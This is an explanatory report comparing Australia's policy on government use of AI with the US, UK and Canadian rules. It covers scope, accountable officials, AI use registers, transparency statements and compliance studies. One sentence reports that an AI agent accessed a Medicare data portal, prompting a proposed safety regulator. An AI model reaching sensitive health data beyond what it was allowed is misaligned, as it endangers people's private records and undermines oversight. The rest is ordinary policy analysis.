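# Australia's policy on government use of AI compared with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada

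## What the four policies cover and how binding they are

The *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* sets common rules for how Australia's federal departments and agencies use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on its technology, writes and oversees the policy. Agencies must make named officials accountable for their use of AI, assess riskier uses before they begin, and publish a general account of how they use it. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States all had rules for their own agencies before Australia did. Like Australia's, those rules apply to public bodies and not to the companies that build AI, which are covered by other laws.

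### Four instruments and their dates

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration, issued the first of the four policies, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in 2019 and gave departments until April 2020 to comply. Departments had begun to automate parts of their dealings with the public, and the Board wanted those decisions to stay lawful, fair and explainable. Before launching a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. The directive remains in force, as amended in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

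The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is narrower because it covers only disclosure. A department can comply without changing anything about the tool it describes. The Cabinet Office published the ATRS in November 2021 as a voluntary template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools to the public in a uniform way. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024.

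In the United States, the rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Its memorandum M-24-10, of March 2024, required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers, list their AI uses and apply minimum safeguards to uses that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind that memorandum in January 2025, and in April OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which is the version to compare with Australia's policy. M-25-21 puts more emphasis on speeding up adoption. It keeps the officers and the lists, and merges the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI".

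Australia's policy grew out of the AI in Government Taskforce, which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) and the industry department ran from September 2023 to June 2024. Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024. At launch, it required agencies to nominate accountable officials, tell the DTA about new high-risk uses and publish statements on their approach to AI, but only strongly recommended staff training (Brookes, *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*). Version 2.0, the current text, dates from 15 December 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, 2025). It makes basic training compulsory and requires agencies to record each use of AI in an internal register, assign it an accountable owner and assess its impact before deployment. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set 15 June 2026 for the first new requirement and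 December 2026 for the rest, so most of the changes in version 2.0 are only now starting to bind agencies.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has since revised the policy without changing its version number. Between May and August 2026 it rewrote the *Standard for AI transparency statements* to have agencies classify their AI use according to a new *Appendix D*, which lists seven patterns of use, such as coding and image processing, and six domains, such as service delivery. This changes how agencies describe their AI but not the policy's scope. APS AI Tracker, an independent site, follows agencies' statements, and in November 2026 its page *Australian Communications and Media Authority* still assessed that agency against version 2.0.

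The dates show that Australia could have borrowed from the other countries' policies, but not that it did. Canada's directive and the UK standard existed before the Taskforce met, and OMB issued M-24-10 in the Taskforce's seventh month. M-25-21 came too late to shape version 1.1 of Australia's policy, but early enough to shape version 2.0. Similarities between the policies are weak evidence of borrowing, because officials in different countries read the same material. In Canada, for instance, the Institute on Governance (2024) and its partner Think Digital scanned 24 AI projects and governance frameworks from a dozen jurisdictions to inform government officials.

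The policy's appendices acknowledge one outside source, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that includes all four compared here. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency takes its definition of AI from the OECD. It also adapted its definition of an "AI incident" from an OECD draft, adding breaches of Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, among other things.

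### Which bodies the rules bind

| Country | Bound | Outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities | The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community; corporate Commonwealth entities, which the DTA only encourages to comply |
| United States | Executive departments and agencies, including government corporations and independent regulators | Intelligence agencies; AI inside national security systems |
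| United Kingdom | Central departments, and arm's-length bodies that serve or deal with the public | Local government and the wider public sector; tools exempt on grounds such as national security |
| Canada | Federal departments | Crown corporations; national security systems |

Under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, a non-corporate Commonwealth entity, such as a department, is legally part of the Commonwealth, while a corporate entity is a separate legal person. The head of a non-corporate entity must govern it consistently with government policy. Corporate entities have that duty only if the finance minister makes a special order. The DTA could therefore bind non-corporate entities with a policy document alone, and it made the policy voluntary for corporate entities.

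Australia's policy does not bind the National Disability Insurance Agency, which decides what support hundreds of thousands of disabled Australians receive, because the agency is a corporate entity. The American memorandum does not exempt government corporations.

Australia's defence exemption is also broader. The US and Canada exempt national security systems but cover the rest of a defence department's work, although the US exempts its Defense Department from the inventory. Australia exempts the entire defence portfolio, so the exemption applies to recruitment tools as well as targeting systems.

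### What counts as covered

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions, recommendations, forecasts or content. The definition covers a model that learned from past cases which claims look fraudulent but, at least on the ordinary reading, not a program that applies a formula somebody typed in. The Australian Taxation Office therefore leaves rules-based analytics out of its account of its AI.

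Canada's directive covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of a human decision-maker in an administrative decision, and its definition expressly includes both rules-based systems and machine learning. The UK standard applies to "algorithmic tools", a term that is also wider than AI and includes statistical models and other complex algorithms. A tool is covered if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions with a public effect. The UK Government gives eligibility for a programme as an example of such an effect, and excludes analytical models that only support broad policy-making.

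Robodebt shows why these choices matter. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used this scheme to calculate welfare debts by computer. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned $26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns $1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the person appears to have hidden $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The system then raises a debt for benefits the person was entitled to. The government pursued more than 400,000 people under the scheme, which a royal commission later found illegal.

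Take that calculation through the four definitions:

- In Australia it falls outside the policy. Services Australia, the welfare agency, is a body the policy binds, and a debt notice is plainly an administrative decision, but dividing by 26 involves no inference.
- In the United States it also falls outside. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote.
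- In Canada it falls inside. The system makes or supports an administrative decision, and its simplicity is no defence.
- In the UK it probably falls inside. The effect on people's benefits is clear enough. The doubt is whether simple averaging is "complex" enough to make the software an algorithmic tool.

Australia's AI policy would therefore not have applied to the country's best-known failure of automated government. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, raises this objection in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), pointing out that most automated decision-making in government uses no AI. Her examples include the tools that calculate aged care packages, whose results neither assessors nor reviewers can override. A definition based on technique also lets an agency stay outside the rules by choosing a cruder tool.

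There is a case for the narrower approach. Government runs on fixed-rule software, and an impact assessment for every program that pays a Medicare rebate would cost a great deal and find few problems. Learned models also bring their own difficulties, since even their developers may be unable to explain a particular output. But Chaney wants to scale the safeguards to the risk, as Canada has roughly done since 2019 through its four impact levels. The cost of assessments justifies light duties for simple systems, but not exempting a simple system that can put someone into debt.

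The boundary of the OECD definition is also less clear than the Robodebt example suggests. In its explanatory material, the OECD counts some knowledge-based systems as AI. These systems draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded, so a large eligibility engine that chains hundreds of rules together might qualify. The DTA refers agencies to the explanatory material and leaves them to apply it.

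Once a system does count as AI, Australia's net is fairly wide. The policy works at the level of the AI use case, a specific application of a system to a task. Under Appendix C a use case is in scope if any one of five conditions holds:

- its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm to people or organisations, to a community, to the environment, or to rights that First Nations peoples and other cultural groups hold collectively;
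- it will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these;
- the public might interact with it directly, or feel a significant impact from it, without human review;
- its design involves personal or sensitive data, or security classified information;
- the DTA directs agencies to treat it as an elevated risk.

The fourth condition probably brings the most uses into scope, because so much government business involves personal data. A tool that summarises case notes for staff is in scope even if it never influences a decision. The American safeguards for high-impact AI apply only when an output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety.

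The DTA excludes incidental uses such as grammar checkers and AI features in internet search. It also lists seven areas where agencies should take particular care over scope, including recruitment, law enforcement, health and the automation of discretionary decisions, though a use in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk. For a general-purpose product such as Microsoft Copilot, an agency can either treat the whole product as one complex use case and apply the measures its riskiest use requires, or handle each use separately.

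Australia's policy exempts early experiments that meet three conditions. The work must not commit the agency to the use case or to design choices that would affect it later, must not risk harming anyone, and must not create or worsen privacy or security risks. Once the agency is likely to go ahead with the use case, it should apply the policy. Canada's exemption is simpler and covers systems still in a test environment. Agencies need more judgement to apply the Australian exemption, because a trial on real personal records could create a privacy risk from the start and so fail the third condition.

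### What happens to an agency that does not comply

None of the four instruments is a statute, but some are more closely tied to legislation than others. The Treasury Board issues Canada's directive under the Financial Administration Act and may respond to a breach with any measure the Act allows. In a 2020 law, the US Congress told OMB to issue guidance on AI, and a later law required agencies to keep inventories, so an agency that kept no inventory would be breaking the law as well as ignoring a memorandum. M-25-21 also requires agencies to stop any high-impact use that cannot meet the minimum practices, unless they have a waiver. The UK standard rests on government policy alone.

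Australia's position is close to the UK's, and the general duty under the 2013 Act backs it. That duty carries no penalty of its own, and the DTA relies mostly on guidance, reporting and publicity. Each agency must include an overview of its compliance in its transparency statement. According to a note in the DTA's standard, two accounting standards bodies missed the 28 February 2025 deadline for their first statements because the DTA had failed to contact them. The DTA reached them on 26 March, they complied the next day, and the DTA published an explanation. Because the DTA was at fault, the case does not show what would happen to an agency that refused to comply. Chaney finds it unclear whether the DTA ensures compliance, and cites academic research suggesting that some agencies fall short.

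A member of the public could not easily enforce the policy in court either. Breach of an administrative policy does not in itself make a decision unlawful in Australia, and the other three instruments give individuals little more basis to sue. Courts can, however, review the decision itself. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared a Robodebt debt unlawful, with the government's consent, because averaged income could not support it under social security law. That ruling did not rely on an AI policy. It came three years after the scheme began, and the person who obtained it had the help of lawyers.

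The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in July 2023, and a Senate committee on AI took up the idea the following year. The government replied to the committee in March 2026, saying that established laws, including administrative law, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks and that its new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator (Australian Government 2026). In July, six ministers went a little further in a joint release, *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues), which committed the Attorney-General to developing a framework to "better regulate the use of automated decision-making within federal agencies". The release gives no date and does not promise a statute. In November, the government proposed a safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov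 proposes AI safety regulator*.

Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require risk assessments for automated government decisions whether or not they involve AI, create a public register, and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman conduct audits, according to a summary on OPAX, an independent site that tracks parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill looks unlikely to pass without government support. Four of the five earlier bills the site lists under her name have dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

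A binding rule takes effect on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will start requiring organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), says in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) that the rule covers decisions a computer program makes or informs. HopgoodGanim Lawyers note in *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* that this includes ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision. The Act applies to federal agencies, including corporate ones, so an agency would have to disclose a Robodebt-style calculation in its privacy policy, but the new rule would not require anyone to check beforehand that the calculation was correct.

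## Responsible officials and registers of AI uses

The Australian policy has few penalties, so it depends on the officials who carry it out in each agency and on the records they keep. The United States required a responsible officer and a register before Australia did.

### The American Chief AI Officer

A Chief AI Officer is the senior official who leads an agency's work on AI. OMB memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), gave every agency 60 days to designate one. The officer could already hold another post, such as chief information officer, but had to have significant expertise in AI.

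M-24-10 gave the officers 21 duties: ten on coordinating AI across the agency, four on promoting it and seven on managing its risks. The memorandum also presumed that AI used for certain purposes affected people's rights or safety. Only the Chief AI Officer could exempt a particular system from this presumption, and only after a documented risk assessment.

M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), keeps the post of Chief AI Officer but cuts its list of duties to ten, puts promoting "responsible AI innovation and adoption" first and drops the duty to promote equity. Chief AI Officers still oversee high-impact AI, and only they can waive a safeguard. But another official can now decide that a system is not high-impact after all, if that official notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief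 AI Officer can reverse the decision. Agencies must also let trained officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level".

The structure around the officers changed little between the two memoranda, consistent with the think tank Brookings' analysis, *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Both require each of the two dozen or so largest agencies to have an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the Chief AI Officer as vice-chair. M-24-10 required the full board to meet at least twice a year, while M-25-21 sets no frequency. OMB also chairs a Chief AI Officer Council, where the largest agencies' officers coordinate their use of AI and share templates. The council will close after five years unless OMB extends it.

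Agencies must tell OMB who their officer is, but neither memorandum requires OMB to publish how many agencies have appointed one. Fifty-six agencies submitted AI inventories for 2025, which roughly indicates the number of appointments because officers are responsible for maintaining the inventories.

### Australia's two officials

Australia began with a governance role. Under the *Standard for accountability* from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), an accountable official is responsible for carrying out the policy, acts as the agency's contact point on AI and tells the DTA about high-risk uses. An agency can give the role to one person or to the chair of a committee, split it between officials, or add it to an existing post. The standard sets no minimum rank and requires no expertise in AI. Unlike the American officer, the Australian official has no power under the standard to grant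 waivers, although an agency can add responsibilities.

This flexibility suits a small agency that can't spare an executive. It also means "the accountable official" may be several people, each answerable for part of the policy.

The AI Plan for the Australian Public Service, which the government released in November 2025, created the second role by requiring agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers to drive adoption. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025), an information pack for agencies, says that "CAIOs' job is to push; AOs' job is to ensure we push safely". Agencies should choose different people for the two roles where possible. The Chief AI Officer does not need to be a technical expert, whereas the American memoranda require expertise. The minister set a minimum rank, the lowest band of the senior executive service, according to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles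 set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025).

Most agencies left the appointments late. On 22 May 2026 only 37 of the 104 non-corporate entities had named a chief AI officer, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing. Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) found that all but two of 106 had done so by 1 July, and one of the two was created that day. Of the 74 corporate entities, which did not have to name an officer, 18 had confirmed a nomination. Agencies could make the appointments this quickly because they had to choose someone from their existing leadership. Information Age understood that the officers would get no extra pay. These figures don't show how much time the officers spend on the role.

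Agencies' own statements show both arrangements at work:

- The agriculture department, DAFF, separates the roles. Its Chief Digital and Data Officer used to be the accountable official and is now the Chief AI Officer. The Chief Information and Security Officer took over as accountable official.
- The National Archives of Australia also has two people. The head of technology is Chief AI Officer, and the Chief Information and Data Governance Officer is the accountable official.
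- IP Australia, the patents and trademarks agency, gave both roles to its Deputy Director General. It told the national audit office, the ANAO, that two appointments would set up a "dichotomy" between driving adoption and answering for its risks.

IP Australia's reasoning is close to the American design, in which one officer both promotes AI and oversees its risks. An official who must answer for failures has a reason to promote AI carefully. But when the two aims conflict, nobody else has the specific job of objecting. The Department of Finance accepts that smaller agencies may combine the roles, but recommends that they state explicitly how the person will manage conflicts between them. An American officer in a large agency at least works under a board with a more senior chair, while the Australian standard only suggests that accountable officials report to whatever governance bodies their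 agency has.

The ANAO's audit, published in June 2026, found that IP Australia's AI policy named the accountable official but did not identify use case owners or define their duties. Appointing a second senior official would not have filled that gap, and the audit does not show which arrangement works better.

At the centre of government, Australia's accountable officials deal with the DTA, while a new AI unit in the Department of Finance convenes the Chief AI Officers. When Information Age reported in July, the DTA had met the accountable officials but not yet the Chief AI Officers.

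Neither Finance's information pack nor the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, which lists the plan's deliverables, credits the United States for the title "Chief AI Officer". The pack warns of falling behind "international peers" without naming any, and the only foreigner it quotes is a co-founder of the UK's Government Digital Service. Startup Daily, however, wrote that the appointments followed similar moves by Presidents Biden and Trump. The shared title and a timetable that began seven months after M-25-21 make American influence likely, but Australia gave its Chief AI Officers only the half of the American role that involves promoting AI.

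### The US inventory

The American register began with an executive order President Trump signed in December 2020, and Congress put it into law in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The early inventories were inconsistent, late and sometimes wrong, according to the trade site FedScoop, but the 2024 edition was better.

Each US agency outside defence and intelligence must list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publish a version on its own website. For the latest round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set deadlines of 22 December 2025 for submission and 28 January 2026 for publication. The Environmental Protection Agency missed the publication deadline, first posting its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) on 10 February.

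The inventory covers AI uses that are in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired. An agency may withhold an entry from the public if the law allows, for example under a freedom of information exemption. It may not do so merely because the tool is internal, or to avoid embarrassment.

The 2025 guidance also simplified reporting for commercial off-the-shelf products. OMB listed 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, transcribing meetings and generating code, which an agency can report together by certifying that they exist. A high-impact use still needs its own entry. Agencies avoid filing hundreds of near-identical forms about office software, but the individual count omits some of the most widespread uses of AI.

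That count reached 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting about half of them (1,818), according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

The growth rate depends on which 2024 total is used. Government Executive gives 1,757, which makes the increase 105%. FedScoop gives 2,133, which makes it 69%, the figure in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The lower total may predate late submissions. Some of the growth also reflects better reporting. FedScoop found that NASA's count rose by about 2,260% to 425 uses, which implies that it had listed only about 18 the year before. NASA therefore accounts for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the government-wide increase. Brookings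 adds that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

### The Australian register

Version 2.0 requires the accountable owner of each in-scope AI use case to enter it in the agency's internal register, carry out its impact assessment and monitor it afterwards. Agencies may split this role too, such as between a business area and a technology area, and owners can delegate the work.

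The register has 13 minimum fields, with two more for high-risk uses. The American inventory has up to 23, with nine more for high-impact uses in full operation. The main differences are these:

| | US inventory | Australian register |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Problem to solve, expected benefits, outputs | What the AI does and its business objective |
| Contact | An email address, which the public version may replace with a general one | Name and email address of the accountable owner |
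| Supplier | Vendor or in-house, with the vendor's name | Name of the underlying product, if any |
| Data | Data used to train or test the model; whether the use involves personal information | No separate field |
| Risk | Whether the use is high-impact; if so, which safeguards are in place | Ratings of inherent and residual risk, meaning risk before and after safeguards |
| Who sees it | OMB and the public | The agency and the DTA |

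The Australian register is better for finding out who is responsible for a system. It can also record a graded risk rating for every use, while the American inventory only separates high-impact uses from the rest. The American inventory's fields are more useful to an outsider who wants to know what data went into a model or which company sold it.

Agencies must send the DTA a copy of the register every six months but do not have to publish it. A member of the public could still request a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how Finance's briefing on the plan became public.

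The registers may also be hard to add up, because the Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies count a general-purpose product as one use or as several. IP Australia counts Microsoft Copilot as a single use, although it had allocated licences to about half its staff by May 2026. Another agency could use the same software for the same tasks and report a dozen uses. A single entry also doesn't show whether staff are summarising documents or generating images.

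Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to name owners for their AI uses and set up registers, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, so there is still little evidence of compliance. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry already has an internal register, and the Digital Transformation Agency records all its own uses and gives each an executive sponsor. Department of Finance officials describe a phased timeline for the policy's requirements that runs to April 2027, so complete evidence may not be available until then.

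The most detailed evidence comes from IP Australia, which has used AI since 2018 and started an inventory in February 2025, well before it had to. The ANAO still found that six commercial generative AI tools for which the agency had bought licences appeared in neither the inventory nor a separate stocktake. The stocktake also left out three uses approved for the inventory. The agency had not finished working out which of its 30 tools fell within the policy. Agencies that have only just begun will probably find the task harder.

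### Canada's new register

Canada now also has a public federal register, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced on 28 November 2025. It launched with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Each entry describes a system's purpose and its current or intended use, and records whether the institution built or bought it. The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

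According to the Government of Canada, officials compiled the first version of its AI register from existing sources, including published impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. A system could easily be missing because nobody had asked about it. The legal scholar Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, treats the dataset as a starting point for consultation, not a model of the final product. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) promises a second version by the end of 2026, and reported "substantial progress" in June. The second version would contain much more than the first, including how developers trained a model and what they did about bias.

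### Training, incidents and complaints

Version 2.0 also adds duties that apply across an agency. Agencies must train all staff in responsible AI use by 15 December 2026, using either the DTA's online module or their own version. Information Age understood in July that more than 100,000 of almost 200,000 public servants had completed the training, but the Department of Finance had counted only about 19,000 completions of the module between July 2025 and March 2026. Either completions rose sharply after March or the two figures count different things, which is possible because agencies can run the module themselves.

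IP Australia required staff to complete a Copilot module before they could get a licence, but the ANAO found that only 31% of licence holders had done so as of September 2025. By the end of May 2026, 70% of the agency's employees had finished the DTA's general course.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Preparedness and operations* also requires agencies to give staff a way to report AI safety concerns and incidents, and to give the public a way, suited to the agency's use of AI, to report concerns. Agencies need a clear process for dealing with incidents, and a senior executive or governance body must oversee the work to fix them. The requirement does not oblige agencies to report incidents to the DTA or publish them. A small agency that uses little AI can meet it by amending existing documents.

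None of the other three instruments imposes the same set of duties. M-25-21 encourages agencies to train their workforce generally, but requires training only for people who operate high-impact AI. For those uses, agencies must also offer a way to give feedback and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum's governance requirements do not include a process for AI incidents. Canada's directive requires training for employees who work with an automated decision system, monitoring for unintended outcomes, and a way for people to challenge a decision, but it does not require basic AI training for every public servant. The UK's ATRS is a disclosure standard and imposes none of these duties.

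## What each government tells the public about its AI

Australia's policy is the only one of the four that does not require agencies to publish descriptions of individual AI systems. Each Australian agency publishes a transparency statement describing in general terms how it uses and governs AI, but it does not have to publish its register of AI uses. British public bodies publish a record for each algorithmic tool, and the American inventory and Canada's published impact assessments also describe individual systems.

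### The Australian statement

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements*, each agency must:

- explain why it uses AI, or why it does not;
- classify its use by usage pattern;
- classify its use by domain;
- state whether the public may interact directly with AI or its outputs, with a brief overview if so;
- state whether AI or its outputs may significantly affect the public, again with a brief overview;
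- outline how it monitors and maintains its AI systems;
- describe the safeguards that protect staff and the public;
- summarise its compliance with the policy;
- give contact details for enquiries and safety concerns.

The patterns and domains are so broad that an agency reporting image processing in service delivery might be reading scanned forms or matching faces. A reader could learn which only from the overview of public impact. Agencies must review the statement at least once a year. They may also describe individual uses or publish their registers, but the standard doesn't require either.

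### The UK record

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish an ATRS record for any tool that significantly influences a decision with a public effect, or that interacts directly with the public. Significant influence includes sorting or scoring cases for a person to decide. Whether a tool is covered depends on its use. Handwriting-recognition software is not covered when it digitises an archive, but it is covered when it reads paper applications for a service, because an applicant with unusual handwriting could be disadvantaged. The duty begins at the pilot stage.

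The UK mandate does not cover civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. In Australia, workplace productivity is the use of AI that agencies report most often. The Australian statement therefore covers all of an agency's AI in little detail, while the UK standard covers in depth only the AI that affects the public.

The exemptions follow the UK's Freedom of Information Act. A department may leave out only what it could lawfully refuse to release if somebody requested the full record under that Act. It might leave out details to protect national security or a supplier's trade secrets, or to stop people gaming a fraud check. Usually it should describe the sensitive part more vaguely and publish the rest. It should withhold the whole record only if it could not even confirm that the tool exists. The UK's Ministry of Defence is not exempt, unlike Australia's defence portfolio.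 It was in the first group of departments that had to comply, and a UK government press release lists a record for one of its tools, Textio.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) divides each record into two tiers, a short summary for the general public and a second tier for specialists such as journalists and academic researchers. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, according to the guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). The table lists the main fields, with entries from a record that HMRC, the UK tax authority, published in June 2025 for its website chatbot.

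| Part of the record | Main fields | HMRC's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Name, description, web address, contact | Answers tax questions and passes some users to a human adviser |
| Owner | Team, senior responsible owner, supplier, procurement method, supplier's access to data | Head of OE Customer Communication Services; Microsoft |
| Rationale | Scope, benefits, previous process, alternatives considered | Runs day and night; covers 60 of more than 120 taxes |
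| Decision process | How the tool fits into the process, scale of use, human review, training, appeals | 5.48 million interactions and 909,000 transfers to advisers in the tax year to 6 March 2025 |
| Tool and model | Architecture, phase, maintenance, inputs, outputs, performance | Matches questions to prewritten answers; 83.03% accuracy on question types it should know |
| Data | Source, quantity, sensitive attributes, representativeness, access and storage | 28,575 samples of user input; no personal data in training |
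| Risks | Impact assessments, risks, mitigations | One "small risk", that users think chatbots are unhelpful |

The accuracy figure means that in testing the chatbot failed on about one in six questions of a type it should have recognised. Yet HMRC does not list wrong or misleading tax guidance among the risks. It also gives the same figure, 5.48 million uses, for the calendar year 2024 and for the tax year up to 6 March 2025, and the two are unlikely to both be right. A long form does not make a department candid or careful, but it lets outsiders check more of what the department says.

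Australia's Treasury tells the public much less. Its statement ruled out any AI that people might "directly interact with or be significantly impacted by without human intervention". *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) points out that this could mean that the public does not interact with the Treasury's AI, that the AI affects people but not significantly, or that people interact with it or are significantly affected by it, but with some human involvement.

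The comparison is a little unfair, since a tax authority has far more contact with the public than a finance ministry. But the UK's finance ministry, HM Treasury, has also published a record, *HERMeS (HMT's Excerpt Retrieval Messaging System)*, for a chatbot that helps staff search internal documents. According to the record, the Chief Data Officer is the responsible owner and no outside supplier was involved. Purely internal chatbots normally fall outside the mandate, so HM Treasury probably disclosed more than it had to.

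Some Australian agencies also disclose more than the minimum. IP Australia's statement described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and interacts directly with the public. Weatherall and colleagues found that specific examples like this were the most useful part of the statements they read.

### Two studies of Australian statements

Weatherall and colleagues work at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. In August 2025, six months after the deadline for the first statements, they began searching the web for them as a technically able member of the public might. They then checked agencies' websites against the information commissioner's list of public bodies, and later against the DTA's own list. They found 110 statements, some of them voluntary, and a team member read them all.

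Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording on public interaction, as the Treasury's did. The researchers blame the standard, because it combined separate questions and agencies could comply by repeating its wording. Fourteen statements did not address human oversight. Seven of those came from agencies that used AI, and in another five cases the researchers could not tell whether the agency did. The eSafety Commissioner's office, for instance, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions. Other agencies promised details once their pilots ended, although the standard makes no exception for pilots.

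The researchers also listed 30 bodies that the policy might bind but for which they could find no statement. This is not a count of breaches, because the list includes the National Disability Insurance Agency, which the policy does not bind. The DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies, and they understood that it considered all 92 bound and compliant. However, that list included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014 and for which the researchers found neither a website nor a statement.

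A second study, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026), found statements from 101 of 173 eligible bodies as of November 2025. It excluded one other eligible body because of a restructure.

The compliance rate depends heavily on which bodies one counts:

- ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI*, an early report of the first study, gave a rate of about 45%, or 101 links from 224 bodies. The 224 included defence, intelligence and corporate bodies, which do not have to publish.
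- Pan and colleagues' figures give 58%. They took 194 bodies from government directories and removed those in defence and intelligence. They describe the remainder as non-corporate entities, but the Department of Finance counted only 104 of those in May 2026, so their list probably includes dozens of bodies that the policy does not bind.
- The DTA's figures give 100%, because it counted only bodies it considered bound.

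The DTA's total is probably the closest to the policy's legal scope, despite the defunct agency. Most agencies bound by the policy seem to have published something, but the more serious weakness is in what they wrote.

Pan and colleagues found that the median statement was 498 words long. Its reading level was 14.16 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. That corresponds to some college education and is almost the same level as the privacy policies of popular mobile apps. All 101 statements mentioned compliance with regulations, but only 74% covered effects on the public and 41% defined AI. Agencies often assured readers that a human makes the final decision, but they rarely explained how that person checks the output or how often anyone overrules it.

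The team also had GPT-5 score the statements for plain language, and none passed the test for simple words. But the test was strict. It treated "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic, and only 3 of 50 other government documents passed it.

Both studies use statements collected before version 2.0 of the policy took effect, so they don't show how agencies are doing under the current standard.

### How the DTA responded

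The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) contacted Weatherall's team after the early results appeared in October 2025. One of the team's complaints was that nobody could look up which agencies had published statements. On 31 March 2026 the DTA (2026) announced a central register to make it easier for the public and researchers to understand how the government uses AI. The register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, is a web page that links to mandatory and voluntary statements in separate lists. The mandatory list includes the Net Zero Economy Authority, one of the 30 bodies for which the team had found no statement.

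The researchers also wanted the DTA or another body to check, at least minimally, what agencies write. The DTA has not done so, and states on the page that it "does not validate or endorse individual statements".

The DTA has, however, rewritten the question that the Treasury's ambiguous sentence answered. Agencies must now answer separately whether the public interacts with their AI and whether it may significantly affect the public, and they can no longer answer no to either merely because a human reviews the output. The researchers had asked for both questions. The DTA did not add a third they had requested, on whether AI makes any decisions without human involvement. The researchers also wanted agencies to list the laws they had considered, but the DTA instead dropped the old requirement to report on compliance with legislation.

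### Uptake in the UK

The UK standard requires much more disclosure, but for years few public bodies met it. In March 2024, a month after the government made the standard mandatory for departments, the National Audit Office reported that only eight of 32 bodies in its survey always or usually complied. The public repository held seven records at the time, according to Computer Weekly.

The UK register held 33 records by January 2025, according to LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’*. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), members of parliament criticised the delay. Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025) reported that they complained of "slow progress" and "only a relative handful of records".

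Elena Hess-Rheingans, a civil servant responsible for the rollout, explains in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that agreeing to something in a meeting does not make teams send in their records. Departments also had to find their tools before they could describe them.

Publication then sped up. The number of records rose from 59 by May 2025 (Government Digital Service, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 by early 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*, OECD AI website). GOV.UK's search index later listed 155 (*Document type*).

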